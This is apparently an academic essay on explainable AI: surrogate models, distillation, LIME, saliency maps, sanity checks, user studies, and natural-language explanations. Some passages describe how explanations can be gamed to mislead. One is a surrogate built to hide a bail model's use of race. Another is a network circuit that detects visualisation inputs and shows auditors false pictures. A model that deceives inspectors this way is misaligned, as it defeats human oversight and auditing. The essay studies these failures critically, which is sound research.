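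Some critics of explainability concede part of this. In remarks about health care quoted by the trade publication HealthExec, Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions in which procedural fairness matters. For those decisions, they would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy as "the price we pay". The exception could cover many decisions, since most people refused by a bank or detained by a court would say that fair procedure mattered in their case.

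A wrong entry in one file is a harder problem for this position. Suppose a man uses 60% of his credit limit, has ten years of credit history and has never missed a payment. The bank's original formula gives him a score of −1.2, so he should get the loan. But a clerk records someone else's two missed payments in his file, which raises his score to 0.4, and the bank refuses him. If one file in a thousand contains such an error, correcting them all would change the model's measured accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little for most tests to detect. A zero-knowledge proof would still succeed, because the bank did apply its rule to the data it held. Bryson's log would contain the two missed payments but would not mark them as false. The man is probably the only person who could spot the mistake.

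Supporters of testing can answer that the bank should show him his file, which would disclose data without explaining the model. That would be enough if the model used three features, but if it used several hundred, some of them built from others, he would need to know which entries had counted against him, and identifying those entries is itself an explanation. If the explanation is of the wrong kind, he may check the wrong entries, as could happen with the notice about delinquency and inquiries.

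### When conditions change

A model's record of accurate predictions supports relying on it only in conditions like those in which it earned that record. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) agree with the reliabilists that accurate tracking can justify believing a model's predictions without explaining why they are right. But this justification covers only the population on which the model was validated, and a good record does not show that the model works the way the world does.

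Afroogh and colleagues mention models that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by detecting patterns in hospital workflow instead of learning how the disease develops. Such a model could pass every test in hospitals with similar routines, then fail at one that reorganised its wards. They count this case against explanations, because the explanations provided with the models had encouraged doctors to rely too heavily on the models. But a faithful explanation would have shown the dependence on workflow, and a hospital that knew this could have retested the model before changing its routines.

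Without that knowledge, the hospital has to wait for errors to accumulate. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 6%. The standard error of an error rate measured on n cases is √(0.05 × 0.95 / n), so the hospital needs about 1,900 cases with known outcomes before a one-point rise equals two standard errors. At 200 such cases a year, that takes nine and a half years. Monitoring catches large failures much sooner, and would reveal a jump from 5% to 20% within a few dozen cases. A bank has to wait longer to detect either change, because borrowers can take years to default.

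Explanations cannot replace this monitoring. A readable formula looks the same after a recession has made it inaccurate, and a developer who reads it beforehand still has to guess which terms will stop working. The asthma term was easy to question because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Few people know that much about most features in a credit model. But when someone has that knowledge, reading the model can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. A careful trial would probably have exposed the pneumonia model's flaw too, but only after some asthma patients in the trial had gone without intensive care.

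## Whether a simplified copy of a model explains it

Doctors could read the pneumonia model, so they could question its asthma term. When nobody can read a model, analysts often read a simplified copy, or surrogate, such as a decision tree or a short weighted sum. Rudin rejects this for high-stakes decisions, but defenders of surrogates reply that people can still learn a good deal about the original from an imperfect copy.

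### Growing a tree from a network's outputs

TREPAN, an early method that Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented, turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. It needs no access to the network's internal workings, only the ability to run it on new inputs:

1. TREPAN runs the network on every training example and uses the outputs as labels in place of the true answers. The tree has to copy the network, including its mistakes.
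2. At each branching point, it looks for the condition that best separates the network's outputs. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that point, it invents more by drawing a random value for each feature from the range seen in the training data, and runs the network on those too.
3. It next expands the branch with the highest value of (share of cases that reach it) × (1 − fidelity there). A branch that 10% of cases reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 and goes ahead of one that 40% of cases reach with 90% fidelity, which scores 0.04.
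4. It stops dividing a branch when nearly all the cases there very probably get the same output, and stops altogether at 15 branching points.

Conventional programs that learn trees from data run short of examples near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN doesn't, because the network can label as many invented cases as it needs. Craven and Shavlik compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns from the true labels:

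| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoter regions in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copied trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. But the copied tree for promoters disagreed with the network in one case out of seven, and anyone who used it to explain the network in those cases would be explaining an output the network did not give.

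### Training a copy on probabilities

A network assigns a probability to every possible answer, including those it doesn't choose. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used these probabilities to train smaller networks, a process they called distillation. They wanted models that needed less computation to run and were not trying to explain the original networks.

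Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and the ratio between the two reveals something about how the network generalises. The numbers are too small to have much effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a *temperature* T. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

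Suppose the raw scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are about 70%, 21% and 9%. The small network is trained to match these *soft targets* at the same high temperature, then used at a temperature of 1.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples used for copying. After they adjusted a single parameter, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s had come from the large network's soft targets for other digits.

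"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs that doesn't depend on any particular form. In that sense, the paper's small network, which was trained to imitate a larger one, had acquired most of the larger one's knowledge, but it was still as unreadable as any other neural network.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made the copy readable. At each branching point, their tree multiplies the pixels x by a learned set of weights w, adds a constant b, and takes the right-hand branch with probability

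p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))).

Each endpoint holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the most probable path gives the answer. A reader can display the weights as pictures. At one decision point where only 3 and 8 remained likely, the weights responded to ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8.

An eight-level tree trained only on the true labels classified at most 94.45% of the MNIST test images correctly. A tree also trained on a network's soft targets reached 96.76%, while the network itself reached 99.21%, so the distilled tree made about four times as many errors as the network. On a dataset of letters described by numerical measurements, distillation raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, but the networks it copied reached 95.9%.

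Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree in place of the network. This satisfies Rudin's demand because the explanation then describes the model that makes the decisions, but the tree is less accurate than the network. If a post office kept the network and used the tree only to explain it, the explanation would describe a different computation. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree "works in a completely different way".

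### Copying a model around one case

A small tree may match a large model poorly overall, but a simple model may match it well near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that relies on this. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, picks a few words, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from whether those words are present.

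Formally, if f is the model, x the input and g a candidate surrogate, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Here z is an altered copy of the text x, and z′ records which words it keeps. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) falls with the distance D between the copy and the original. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance 0.018. L is therefore the surrogate's error near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For texts, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero up to a chosen number of words and to infinity beyond it.

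A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME's explanation of how it classified one message showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so testing on them didn't reveal the fault.

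Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. A model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no list of image patches can express. If the model's output bends sharply even close to x, no weighted sum will fit it. LIME can at least report how well the surrogate fits the altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME introduces further uncertainty when it samples neighbouring inputs and fits a model to them.

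The analyst also has to decide which inputs count as close to the applicant's. In the earlier example, the score rises with credit use up to 80% and then dips slightly, and the applicant is at 90%. A surrogate fitted to inputs between 85% and 95% will show her score falling as credit use increases, while one fitted to inputs between 30% and 100% will show it rising. Both accurately summarize the model over their own ranges, but only the narrow one shows what a small change would do to her score.

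### Matching outputs for a different reason

A surrogate can have a high fidelity score even if it relies on a different factor from the model it copies. Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses everyone who has missed a payment and approves everyone else. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a surrogate to the model's decisions on 100 past applicants, and the surrogate refuses everyone who uses more than 80% of their credit limit.

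| | Uses more than 80% of the limit | Uses 80% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Has missed a payment | 38 | 3 |
| Has not missed a payment | 2 | 57 |

The model and the surrogate agree on 95 applicants, refusing 38 and approving 57. They agree so often because people who miss payments also tend to use most of their credit. But the surrogate doesn't give the right reason for any of the model's 41 refusals. It attributes 38 of them to credit use, which doesn't affect the model's decisions, and predicts approval for the other three. Any of those 38 applicants who paid down their debt and reapplied would still be refused.

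If two features always move together, a surrogate can agree with the model perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with a model that outputs 1 whenever feature B is at least zero, and a surrogate that outputs 1 whenever feature A is at least zero. When A and B are equal in every real case, the surrogate has 100% fidelity but its reason is always wrong. This proves in general what Rudin argued about ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, that matching a model's outputs cannot establish that a surrogate reaches them for the same reasons.

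The bank could find the error by changing one entry at a time. Cutting a refused applicant's credit use to 30% would leave the model's output unchanged, while removing her missed payments would reverse it. TREPAN does something similar with invented cases. If software drew the two features separately for each invented applicant, the surrogate and the model would agree on only about 52% of them, and a tree fitted to such cases would split on missed payments. But Craven and Shavlik, like most researchers, calculated fidelity scores on real test cases, where the two features are still correlated, so a high score is compatible with the model using either one.

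### A surrogate that hid race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and most often wanted to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts about the defendant's record. It was right on 83.28% of held-out cases from US state courts. They fitted three surrogates to the model, controlling which of the four facts each could use. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, assigned at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

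| What the student saw | Fidelity | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two facts about the defendant's record | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is one student in eleven. The gap between the top and bottom rows is still too large to attribute to chance. The students had also read beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently helped little.

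Lakkaraju and Bastani designed two of the surrogates to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary surrogates mislead people. But a developer could mislead people in good faith by leaving race out of a surrogate because the law forbids using it. The fidelity score would not reveal the problem, since the most misleading surrogate scored within a percentage point of the one that included race.

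Rules that leave out race give the same output for 98.2% of defendants, so the hidden reason hardly matters to the overall pattern of detention. A student worried about that pattern should have objected to every version. The hidden reason does matter to a court that has to decide whether the state treated a defendant differently because of race, and to the defendants in the remaining 1.8%.

Peters (2024) is more optimistic in *Living with Uncertainty*, arguing that LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, let developers and users check whether a sensitive feature unduly affected a model's output. That is plausible for a developer who can run the model and chooses to include race among the features that the method varies. The law students could not make that choice because they received a finished surrogate. Of six other participants who could query the explanation software themselves,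 for instance about how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model. People with a reason to deceive can also game post-hoc methods to hide what a model relies on, as Sullivan (2024) notes in *SIDEs*.

### Copies that draw on more than outputs

If outputs alone can't settle the reasons, the surrogate can be built from the model's internal workings as well. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree using the network's structure as well as its outputs. This makes it provably faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the network's internal states reflect the tree's intermediate computations, which are the paths down from its root. Where that holds, the tree's branches would correspond to something the network computes, which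 TREPAN does not guarantee. The theorem applies to networks that meet this condition, and a given bank's network may not.

A language model's account of its own answer may also draw on information that an outside analyst lacks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, liken such a self-explanation to a LIME surrogate, because both should help someone predict the model's output on similar inputs. In their test, a second language model sees a question about, say, a patient's heart disease, along with the first model's answer. It then predicts the first model's answer for another patient who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. They calculate

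(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

For example, a rise from 80% to 86% gives 0.3, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the figure ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged access to their own decision criteria.

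The measure has the same weakness as fidelity scores, though. The comparison cases come from real records, so an explanation that names the wrong one of two correlated features can still improve predictions, except on pairs of cases where the two don't vary together.

### Whether a false model can explain

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, thinks that critics ask too much of surrogates. He responds to what he calls the rationalisation objection. According to this objection, a surrogate works very differently from the model and sometimes gives different outputs, so it can only rationalise the model's decisions. Fleisher answers that scientists gain real understanding from models they know to be false. A standard example is the ideal gas law,

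pressure × volume = amount of gas × constant × temperature,

which assumes that the particles of a gas never interact. Real particles do interact, yet the law helps explain why a balloon's size changes with altitude. Fleisher concludes that a surrogate needs neither perfect fidelity nor a similar algorithm to give people an adequate understanding of a model. *Idealization and Explainable AI* makes the comparison specific to LIME, whose short weighted sums leave out causally unimportant features and highlight the ones that determine the output.

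Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no defect, but asks which falsehoods are harmless. She applies the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that a good idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't. Physicists can check that the gas law meets this condition. A more exact equation adds terms for the interactions between particles, and those terms contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature. They matter at high pressure, so physicists use another law there.

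Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. The distance that road pollution travels affected the answer to the question people were using the model to study.

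By this standard, the surrogate that blamed credit use fails despite its 95% fidelity, because it leaves out the one feature that made a difference. A LIME explanation that omits a hundred words with negligible effects could pass. The bank can't tell from the fidelity score which kind of surrogate it has. It has to change the omitted features in the original model's input and see whether the output changes, which is the counterpart of adding terms to the gas law. Features can also matter only in combination, so checking a large model thoroughly may take many runs.

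Sullivan concludes from a qualitative analysis that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods are subject to "idealization failure", and she suggests remedies. If she is right, Fleisher's argument shows that surrogates can explain a model, but not that the ones in common use do.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez discusses *toy models*, a looser kind of scientific model. They need not resemble or even approximate their targets, yet they help people understand theoretical concepts and possible arrangements of a system. One of his examples is Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. A toy model might teach a loan officer how features can interact in general, but it gives a refused applicant little help because she needs to know which features decided her own case.

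### From the model to the world

The analogy with the gas law is also limited because the law explains how gases behave, whereas a surrogate represents another model. Oh and Jin stress that a model's good record does not show that it works the way the world does. They argue that a perfectly faithful explanation would not show this either, because faithfulness concerns only whether the explanation matches the model.

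DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish the left side of an image from the right. They confirmed this by swapping markers between images of infected and uninfected patients, which changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted infection only because the two groups of images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

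More data exposed the problem in that case, but Oh and Jin then consider a clue that might hold everywhere, such as how staff position patients for the X-ray. If sick patients lay differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers could test, a model that used posture and one that used the lungs would make identical predictions on all the available images, so validation on those images couldn't distinguish them. A faithful explanation would show that one model used posture, but not whether posture had anything to do with the disease. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, which need support from other evidence.

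The bank has the same problem with correlated features, and the remedy in both cases is to vary one feature while holding the others fixed. The bank can do that in seconds by changing one entry and running its model again. A medical researcher would have to alter the X-ray images or find a ward that positions every patient the same way, and would need some knowledge of the disease to choose the right test.

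## What visual explanations show and what viewers take from them

An analyst who wants to alter an X-ray and rerun a network on it must first decide which part to alter. A saliency map is supposed to help by colouring the areas that affect the network's output.

### How software colours the picture

An image classifier gives every class, such as "wolf", a score S. The simplest saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented, shows how steeply the score changes with each pixel xᵢ:

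∂S/∂xᵢ.

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the wolf score by 0.02, that pixel's gradient is 2. Software can calculate the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Once a network is almost certain that a photograph shows a wolf, a slight change to any pixel may barely move the score, even if the wolf's head matters a great deal. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradients over a series of images running from a blank picture to the full photograph, then multiplying by the pixel values. A simpler method, *gradient × input*, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. *Guided Backpropagation* discards negative values during the backward pass, which makes the resulting explanation image crisper.

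Selvaraju and colleagues took a different approach in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of *feature maps*, coarse grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM gives grid Aᵏ, which has Z cells, the weight

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

the average effect on the class score of raising a cell's value. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

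map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

Suppose there are two grids of four cells each. One responds to pointed ears and has a 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. The other responds to snow and has a 3 in both bottom cells. If their weights for "wolf" are 0.1 and 0.5, the top left cell gets 0.4 and each bottom cell gets 1.5, so the bottom of the photograph lights up. If their weights for "husky" are 0.6 and −0.4, only the top left lights up. The viewer sees the sum of the weighted grids, enlarged to cover the photograph, and can't tell which pattern made a cell bright.

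*Feature visualisation* examines a single unit of the network rather than a single photograph. Software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. For a unit that responds to feathers, the result might be a feathery texture that appears in no real photograph.

### Scrambling the network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It doesn't use a trained network, so its output can't explain one, yet that output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether saliency maps change when the network does, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

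"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of maps that highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and continuing until nothing learned remains. A variant randomises single layers separately. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a map looks the same for one of these networks as for the properly trained one, it can't be explaining what the trained one learned. The networks tested included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

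The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed because its map stayed the same however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's map changed but still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted it.

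Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Randomising only the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several more blocks of layers were randomised. This is partly because both methods multiply by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still resembles the original, especially when its background is black.

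Adebayo and colleagues found another reason by analyzing a very simple network that slides one small filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. In a photo of a bird against an even sky, the positions within a patch of sky are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At the bird's edge, the mix of active and inactive positions changes, and the gradient changes with it. The gradient map will therefore trace the bird's outline even if the filter is random, and a viewer who expects a bird classifier to look at the bird will think the map is right.

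### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images may have produced some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so if a random network also responds to it, an accurate method should give similar maps for the trained and random networks. They therefore built tasks with a known correct answer. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both halves for an untrained one. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

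Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. A method that produced random noise would score very well, because two patches of noise are not similar. But an accurate map should partly survive when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers ignore the lake behind a golfer, the upper layers can't respond to it, and an accurate map will leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured how the output changed. Guided Backpropagation did better on this second test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

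Their point about lower layers doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same in the original experiments even when every layer was random. Neither paper disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified is sensitive to randomisation. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, though a failure on one task may not be conclusive. Passing it establishes little, because a method can pass both of the original tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

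Recent papers routinely apply the test to new methods, and their results depend heavily on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied it to a medical-imaging network that produces its own maps. The maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical patterns, which looks like a clear failure. But the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested a method whose maps can resemble edge detection. On 100 photographs, the areas selected before and after randomisation shared only about 4% of their combined area. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), maps for a driving network's steering output kept a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals after full randomisation. The paper attributes the remaining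 correlation to the geometry of the input, which would mean that much of such a map comes from the road scene rather than from anything the network learned.

### Viewers who noticed the snow

The best-known evidence for visual explanations comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light area at the bottom.

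"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. It got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background.

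| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations evidently helped these students find the fault. But every student answered the same questions twice, and no control group answered the second time without explanations. The study also didn't test a good classifier, so it can't show whether the highlighting would have reduced trust in one that deserved it. The students were doing a developer's job, and Afroogh and colleagues accept that such tools are useful for debugging, though they reject them as explanations for users.

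The *Grad-CAM* paper also tested whether viewers could tell which of two kinds of object in a photograph a map was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. In a shorter *Grad-CAM* paper (2016), viewers compared maps from two networks that had made the same prediction, and with Guided Grad-CAM they rated the network known to be more reliable clearly higher. Guided Grad-CAM later failed the randomisation test, so a map that helps people choose between networks can still look the same after a network's learned weights are randomised.

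Other studies measured little more than which maps viewers preferred. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) showed 13 people pairs of maps for 250 images, told them what each image contained, and asked which map described the object better. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, with the remaining points assigned to maps judged similar. The paper treats this preference as evidence that viewers trusted the network more. But viewers asked this question will prefer a map that covers a whole dog even if the network relied only on the dog's collar.

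### Spotting a wrong prediction

A harder test is whether maps help people notice the network's mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the bird studies, participants were not bird experts and never saw the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

When participants saw one prediction with its Grad-CAM map, they accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in errors. However, the study had no group without maps, so participants may have been inclined to believe the computer anyway. The five-point gap does show that the maps gave them little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

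In another task, participants saw four candidate species, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the network was wrong, they could still identify its choice 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave them some information about the network, but not what they needed to correct it.

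Participants still valued the explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

*HIVE* also covered models that justify a prediction by matching parts of the image to *prototypes*, small patches from training photographs. For one such model, the correlation between its similarity scores and people's ratings of the same matches was only 0.06. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the questionnaire used in this part of the study for requiring overly fine ratings and presenting the prototypes differently from how the models use them. This criticism doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

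### Predicting what the network will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured simulatability directly, with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, and most groups also saw a map for each image. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. One group saw maps that software had made from the photographs alone, to check whether any picture would help by holding people's attention.

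The three tasks involved a version of the wolf and husky problem, two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by leaf shape, and two fox species that a standard network often confused. Each task was of interest largely because of cases where ordinary knowledge would not give the network's answer. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last round.

| Maps shown while learning | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
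|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Made without the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves, which supports Ribeiro and colleagues' result with separate groups of people. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad helped with the leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

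Colin and colleagues measured the maps' faithfulness by deleting the pixels marked as most important and recording how far the class score fell. Some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful to people, so greater faithfulness did not explain the successes. With only six methods, this is weak evidence of a general conflict between faithfulness and usefulness, but it is a good reason not to substitute a deletion score for tests with people.

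Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed in the fox task because they show where to look but not what to look for. A bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the network responded to its length, colour or outline, and both species have similar ears. In the wolf task, snow and grass look so different that knowing where to look was enough. This fits the finding that the highlighted areas of the two classes were most alike in the fox task, although three tasks can't establish that this similarity caused the failure.

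These experiments used older networks, such as ResNet-50. Larger networks may not solve the problem, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that their explanations do not consistently pick out the object better. In any case, Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between how well an explanation picks out the object and viewers' confidence in a prediction.

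### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation produces pictures meant to show what each unit in a network responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show that these pictures can be completely unrelated to how the network handles photographs. They added a small circuit to a trained network, including a detector that tells photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. When the input is a photograph, one altered unit responds to feathers. During visualisation, the circuit switches to a different unit, and the picture shows a donut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a different network produce nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy.

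Few developers would sabotage their own network this way, though a firm might do so to hide something from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined ordinary networks. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows what the network detects in real cats, it should activate much the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. They found that the network mostly processes visualisations along different paths from natural images, and concluded that visualisations don't explain how it processes natural images. They still consider visualisations useful for studying networks, but prove that nobody can guarantee their reliability without already knowing a good deal about the network.

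*Feature Accentuation* (2024) alters a real photograph to strengthen a unit's response. Using a trained network, the method shifted a picture of a junco, a small songbird, towards the chosen species. When layers were randomised, the picture shifted towards seemingly random targets and eventually stopped changing. The method therefore depends on what the network learned, but this check doesn't establish that the network processes the altered photograph as it would an ordinary one.

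### A bright patch on a scan

Suppose a hospital's network flags a chest X-ray for pneumonia, and a plain gradient map is brightest over the lower left lung. The map shows that small changes to those pixels would change the score more than small changes elsewhere. A radiologist who sees a pale shadow there will probably conclude that the network recognised the shadow as a sign of infection. But a network that had learned to associate drainage tubes with sick patients could produce the same bright patch if a tube crossed that area.

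Choosing another method may change only the picture. *qZACH-ViT* compares several maps of the same prediction for one medical image. Some mark a narrow strip near the bottom, while others spread over much of the image. One of the paper's training procedures also produced a smoother map in an example where the network's answer was wrong. The paper therefore warns readers to treat the maps as evidence about the model, not as proof of medical correctness.

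The hospital can find out more by making two edited copies of the X-ray, one with only the shadow removed and one with only the tube removed, and running the network on each. DeGrave and colleagues used this kind of test when they swapped the markers on their X-rays. If the score drops only when the tube is removed, the radiologist learns that the network relied on the tube in that image.

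## Whether explanations in words report what a model did

An explanation in words could have stated whether the network responded to the shadow or to the tube, which the bright patch could not show the radiologist. Sun observes that people find explanations in natural language more plausible, and that these explanations aren't limited to marking parts of the input. That freedom also makes them hard to check, because a sentence can cite a reason that played no part in the answer.

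### Learning to write people's reasons

Early systems learned to explain by imitating what people wrote. Hendricks and colleagues (2016) trained one on people's descriptions of bird photographs. After a network identified the species, the system wrote a sentence citing visible features that distinguish that species from others. Camburu and colleagues (2018) collected people's reasons for judging that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for the dataset e-SNLI.

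Imitation training makes the words that people wrote more probable. If wₜ is the t-th word of a human explanation, the software minimises

−Σₜ log p(wₜ | the earlier words, the input, the answer).

Nothing in this sum measures what the classifier relied on. Suppose the first sentence is "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the second is "A man is asleep". A person would explain the contradiction by writing that nobody can play guitar while asleep. A classifier might have learned only that second sentences about sleep are usually contradictions in this dataset, and might ignore the first sentence. A system trained on human explanations would still write that nobody can play guitar while asleep, and the training would reward it for doing so.

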